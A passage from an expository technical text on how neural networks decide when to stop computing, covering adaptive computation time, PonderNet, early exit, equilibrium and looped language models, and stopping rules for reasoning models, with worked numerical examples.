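|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| After pass 1 | (blank) | channel | (blank) | (blank) |
| After pass 2 | The | channel | (blank) | and |
| After pass 3 | The | channel | opens | and |

The model settles on "and" before "opens", although "opens" comes first in the text. The order of the passes still matters. Suppose two blanks stand for the name of a city, and the model gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" equal probability. If it fills both blanks on the same pass and chooses each word separately, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. If it fills them on different passes, the later choice can depend on the earlier one.

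It is natural to count the whole process as one run, because people rarely want to explain a draft full of blanks. But the argument about the cache changes, because attention in most of these models works in both directions. Filling in "opens" can therefore alter the states at "The" and "channel", so a program that reuses states from an earlier pass only approximates what the network would compute from the new draft, even with perfect arithmetic.

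The number of passes can also differ from the number of tokens. If an 80-layer diffusion model fills in 1,000 tokens over 20 passes, its longest chain has at most 80 × 20 = 1,600 layer computations, compared with 80,000 for an autoregressive model of the same depth.

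## Finding what ends the process: fixed depth, early exit and learned stopping

A ribosome stops adding amino acids when it reaches a stop codon, so a long protein takes more cycles than a short one. A forward pass through a 24-layer transformer ends after layer 24 regardless of what the layers compute, so predicting an obvious next word takes as many layers as predicting one halfway through a difficult proof.

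The last layer can still mark a termination condition in the mechanists' sense, because that term refers to the state that counts as the end, not to what stops the process. The probabilities after the last layer are what someone explaining the next word wants to explain. But the designer chose the number of layers before the network had any input, like a baker who decides in advance to take bread out after 40 minutes. A baker who instead waits until the middle reaches 95°C may also end up with a baked loaf, but the stopping time then depends on the loaf.

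A stop signal can come at the wrong time. For example, a mutation can put a stop codon in the middle of a gene, and the ribosome then releases an unfinished protein. Networks that take a variable number of steps might stop because they have reached a result, because a learned score has passed a threshold, or because they have hit a limit.

### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many steps to take. The network applies the same operation repeatedly to one input. After step n, an extra unit turns the state s_n into a halting score:

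$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h)$$

W_h and b_h are learned weights, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The network adds up the scores and stops at step N, the first at which the total reaches 1 − ε. The remainder R is what the scores before step N leave over from 1:

$$N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_n \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

Graves set ε to 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.99. With a threshold of 1, the network could never stop after one step, because a single score is always below 1. The answer is an average of the outputs from all the steps, each weighted by its halting score, except the last, which is weighted by R.

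Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.4, and each output is the probability that the answer to a question is "yes".

| Step | Halting score | Running total | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 4, so the network stops there, with a remainder of 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Its answer is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.135 = 0.635, although the last step outputs 0.9. This is awkward for a mechanist who wants one privileged end state, because step 3 counts three times as much as the final step. Graves expected the weight to concentrate on a single step as training went on, which would remove the difficulty.

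Without a penalty for extra steps, the network tends to take as many as it can. Training therefore adds τ(N + R) to the error, where τ sets the size of the penalty per step. In the example, N + R is 4.15. If the third score rose to 0.6, the total would reach 1 after three steps, and N + R would fall to 3.6. The developer chooses τ, so the stopping point depends on that choice as well as on the progress of the calculation.

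In one test, the network had to determine whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one step were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a small enough penalty on extra steps, the average error was below 5%, and the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of values to check. When the task was to add numbers, the networks that used the fewest steps took about one per digit. Graves capped most runs at 100 steps, but the trained networks stopped well before that.

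The number of steps did not always match the difficulty of the problem. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate, the easiest case in that task. On Wikipedia text, adaptive computation time hardly improved predictions. The network took extra steps at the spaces between words, but not within random ID numbers, which more computation could not help it predict.

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the method to the layers of an image network and fixes the last layer's score at 1. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the network halted or ran out of layers.

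### Halting as a probability

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat each score as the probability of stopping at a step, given that the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j),$$

where λ_n is the score at step n. The scores from the example now give probabilities of 0.1, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.14 for the first four steps, and leave a 21% chance that the network continues. The network makes a random draw after each step and, when it stops, uses that step's output alone. The end state therefore gives the answer, but two runs on the same input can have different lengths.

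Graves had also tried treating the scores as probabilities and penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to avoid the penalty. They put most of the probability on the first step, kept computing, and made their final outputs so large that these dominated the average output. A halting score can therefore be high long before the network has finished its useful computation. PonderNet's training averages the errors of the steps instead of their outputs, so a bad first answer with a high weight would increase the loss substantially.

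PonderNet's training also pulls the halting probabilities toward a distribution chosen in advance. On the odd-or-even task, Banino and colleagues chose a distribution with an average of ten steps, but the trained network used about three. They then trained networks on lists with up to 48 ones and minus ones and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet took about five steps and was almost always right, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet matched the accuracy of a transformer that used adaptive computation time, but took 1,658 steps instead of 10,161.

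### Stopping when the prediction is confident

A program can also stop partway up an ordinary stack of layers, which engineers call early exit. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) read out next-token probabilities after each layer of an 8-layer decoder, the part of their model that writes text. The program stops at a layer if the top token's probability exceeds the second's by a large enough margin.

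The researchers set the threshold by choosing how much the text may differ on average from the full model's, then calibrating on sample texts so that this limit holds with 95% confidence. At one setting, the model averaged 5.7 layers per token for news summaries, 3.4 for translations and 1.7 for short answers to questions. A rule that instead waited for successive states to become similar used all eight layers for the summaries, so a prediction can evidently reach high confidence while the state behind it is still changing.

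Schuster and colleagues also measured how early the model could have stopped. They found the full model's choice for each token, then exited at the first layer that agreed with it. This used an average of 1.53 of the model's eight layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, against 38.32 for the full model. This model usually reaches its choice of token long before the last layer. But the method can't serve as a practical stopping rule, because finding the full model's choice requires running all eight layers.

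### Stopping when the state settles

Equilibrium models come closest to a mechanism that ends at a particular state. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) starts from the observation that when a network repeats the same layers, its state often converges to a fixed point, which further repetition would leave unchanged. The model's output is defined by that point:

$$z^* = f(z^*, u)$$

Here u is the input and f is the repeated layer or group of layers. Suppose f(z, u) = z/2 + u and u is 1. If the state z starts at 0, it becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a computer can also solve for the fixed point directly, without going through the layers. Solving z = z/2 + 1 gives 2 without any of the intermediate states. The end state is then more fundamental to the model than the number of steps, the reverse of an ordinary forward pass.

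According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), the number of repetitions needed depends on how strongly f pulls different states together and how difficult the input is. In practice, a program stops when the state changes by less than some tolerance, but this test can stop the program too early if the pull is weak. With a tolerance of 0.01, the example stops after eight steps at 1.992. The rule 0.9z + 0.2 has the same fixed point but stops after 30 steps at 1.915, because its steps become small well before it reaches that point.

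A network may not need to reach equilibrium to give good answers. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that networks repeating a layer a fixed number of times could be faster and more accurate than equilibrium models.

Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, apply the same block of layers several times for each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one, Huginn, with a random number of loops that averaged 32. With one loop, it solved none of the GSM8K math problems, and with 32 it solved 42% by the more lenient of two scoring methods. On the easier HellaSwag benchmark, it was close to its best score after eight loops.

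Huginn was not trained to determine when to stop. Geiping and colleagues ended its loop once the KL divergence between successive predictions fell below 0.0005. This lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56 out of ten. It averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the speed of convergence doesn't always match what people would call difficulty.

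The states converge for many tokens, but for some they orbit or drift steadily in one direction. A stopping rule that requires convergence might never end the process for those tokens.

### Learned exits in looped models

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models, which run up to four loops and have a learned exit gate. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 79% on GSM8K, against 73% for a conventional model with four billion parameters. The gate computes the exit probabilities p_n with PonderNet's formula. Instead of drawing from these at random, it adds them up and exits at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q.

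With the scores from the earlier example, the totals after loops 1, 2 and 3 are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.65. If q is 0.5, the model exits at loop 3 because the scores have brought the total past q. If q is 0.9, it exits at loop 4 because it has reached the loop limit, and the formula assigns all the remaining probability to the last loop. The records show both exits in the same way, as the total passing q.

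Without a correction, the gate would put nearly all its probability on the last loop. Later loops usually make better predictions, so they gain probability and a larger share of the training, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues therefore reward the gate for spreading its probability across loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the error by more than about 0.005, so its score is at least meant to track when further loops stop helping.

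In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a router assigns each token a number of passes through a shared block. In one set of experiments, the best learned router averaged 39.5% across six benchmarks and the entry marked as random averaged 38.7%, so learning to choose the depth added little accuracy there.

### States that later tokens need

Early exit leaves gaps in the states that later tokens attend to. Suppose an 8-layer model exits at layer 2 for "opens" but runs all its layers for the next token, "and". At layer 5, attention for "and" requires a state for "opens" that the model never computed.

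Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's state to all the skipped layers, each of which computed its own keys and values from it. The small drop in the summary score, from 38.32 to 38.24, includes the damage from this copying. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02, presumably because each layer had learned to work with its own keys and values.

Looped models have an advantage here because they compute keys and values with the same weights on every loop. In Huginn, a later token can attend to the deepest keys and values available for each earlier token.

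Ouro's published code avoids the problem by never exiting early. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that the code runs all four loops for every token and then uses the gate to choose which loop's state to read out. The gate determines the answer, but the computation always ends after four loops, and the loops after the one the gate chose still supply states to later tokens.

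Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, let tokens actually exit early. If a token exits after loop 2, later tokens use its loop-2 cache entries whenever they need deeper ones. Without retraining, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro averaged 62.3% on six benchmarks with 2.83 loops per generated token, against 62.1% with all four loops.

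### Whether exits come when the work is done

The gate's timing is a poor guide to when the model settles on a token. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded the top choice after every loop in eight models. In six of them, the top choice for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers did not change after the first loop. Ouro's gate signaled an exit 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the choice was final, and the gate in another model, LoopUS, signaled one 16.6 loops after. This lag depends partly on the threshold, since a lower threshold gives earlier exits.

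One loop may still not be enough, because a few wrong tokens can ruin a solution. Mishra and colleagues found that running the smaller Ouro model for two loops instead of four lowered its GSM8K score from 77% to 59%.

The limit itself can become part of what a network has learned. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, although it was trained with four. The basic models predicted the next token of a prompt best after three or four loops, and in the smaller one accuracy then fell from 0.605 to 0.580. This is some evidence that the fourth loop is a learned endpoint as well as the point where the program stops. But the versions of Ouro with extra training in reasoning made their best predictions on most prompts after one or two loops, so the number of loops used in training doesn't always determine which loop is the endpoint.

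Harder problems made little difference to the loops. The number of times the top choice changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of math problems. Mishra and colleagues found that Ouro's exits cluster at loops 2 and 3, and that neighboring tokens usually exit at the same loop. They trace this to training that rewards a spread of exit probabilities for every token, easy or hard. Rewarding a spread only across whole batches of text would let individual tokens differ more.

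*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Letting each token exit separately gave better GSM8K scores than running every token for a fixed number of loops equal to the average, with both Ouro's gate and Huginn's convergence rule. The exits must therefore carry some information about which tokens need more loops.

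A simple measure of convergence or confidence may carry as much of that information as a learned score. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, note that a gate both chooses the exit and determines how much training each loop receives. When they trained models for modular arithmetic without a gate, giving each loop a fixed share of the training, simple confidence rules often matched or beat the learned gates.

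Pagadala compared stopping rules on 8,517 multiple-choice questions, using complete four-loop runs to estimate how many loops each rule would save. A trained classifier saved about 0.1% more of the loops than a rule based on the KL divergence between successive answers, a difference well within the margin of error. Compared with Ouro's gate, the classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops when Pagadala chose thresholds using a strict rule for limiting lost accuracy, but 2.2 points less under a looser rule. Claims that one kind of stopping score is better therefore need to include the rule for choosing thresholds.

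### How a text comes to an end

When a language model writes, the number of forward passes can depend on the text even if the number of layers is fixed. On every pass, the model scores an end-of-text token along with the ordinary words in its vocabulary. Generation ends when the program picks this token or reaches a maximum length. The token resembles a stop codon, except that the model produces it itself.

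Reasoning models have a second marker, which ends the chain of thought and begins the answer. This marker is also one of the possible next tokens, and it can be almost as probable as the most likely one. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the most likely next token has a probability of 0.45 and the marker 0.40. *ThinkBrake* (2025) inserts the marker if the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, here 0.12, is small enough.

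*ThinkRouter* (2026) instead inserts the marker after the model has been confident about several next tokens in a row. But a model can be confident about each token while copying out an equation, long before it has computed the solution.

In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), the model reasons by feeding vectors rather than words back into itself. It stops when one of these vectors points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the end marker. In preliminary checks, the similarity between the two vectors typically stayed below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply close to the answer, so moderate changes to the similarity threshold for stopping made little difference. This suggests that the stopping point reflects a real change in the process rather than an arbitrary cutoff.

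Developers can also override the model's own stopping point. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. If the reasoning gets too long, the program adds the end marker. If the model produces the marker too soon, the program replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

If models stopped reasoning only when they had a result, harder problems should usually produce longer texts. *m2sv* (2026) tested this with problems that require matching a map to a street-level photograph. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more as the problems got harder. Versions of the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B trained for the task wrote about the same amount at every level, even though training had made them more accurate. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) calls the correlation between length and complexity brittle and objects to treating length as a measure of thinking.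 *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) points out that a longer text might also reflect a different kind of process. Even where length follows difficulty, then, it is weak evidence that a model stops because it has a result.

### Separating a result from a score or a limit

The cause of a stop can be found by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the limit ended the run | If a score ended the run |
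|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | The run gets longer | The run stops at the same step |
| Make the score harder to satisfy, leaving the states as they were | The run stops at the same step | The run gets longer |

Neither test shows whether the process had reached its result. A run can hit its limit long after the answer has settled, and a score can end a run too early. To find out, one has to make the run stop earlier or later than it did and check whether the answer changes.

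*ESTAR* (2026) uses this idea to define a safe stopping point in a chain of thought as any point where forcing the model to stop would give the same answer as letting it finish. Some models seem to continue well past this point. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that further training reduced one model's average length from 4,882 to 2,915 tokens on one benchmark while its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.8%. But training changes the reasoning as well as its length, so this is weaker evidence than cutting off the original text would be.

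Forcing a model to continue can show whether it stops too early. Muennighoff and colleagues added "Wait" when their model tried to stop, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, so it had sometimes tried to stop too early. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems.

A learned score might also reflect only the number of steps taken. Geiping and colleagues suggest that Huginn could use its steadily drifting states to count its loops. A gate that relied on such a count would stop at a sensible average time without detecting whether the work was finished. Starting the process closer to its result can test for this, because a gate based only on a count would still stop after the same number of loops. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, Huginn met its convergence rule one or two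 loops sooner, so its stopping time depended on how far the state started from its result.
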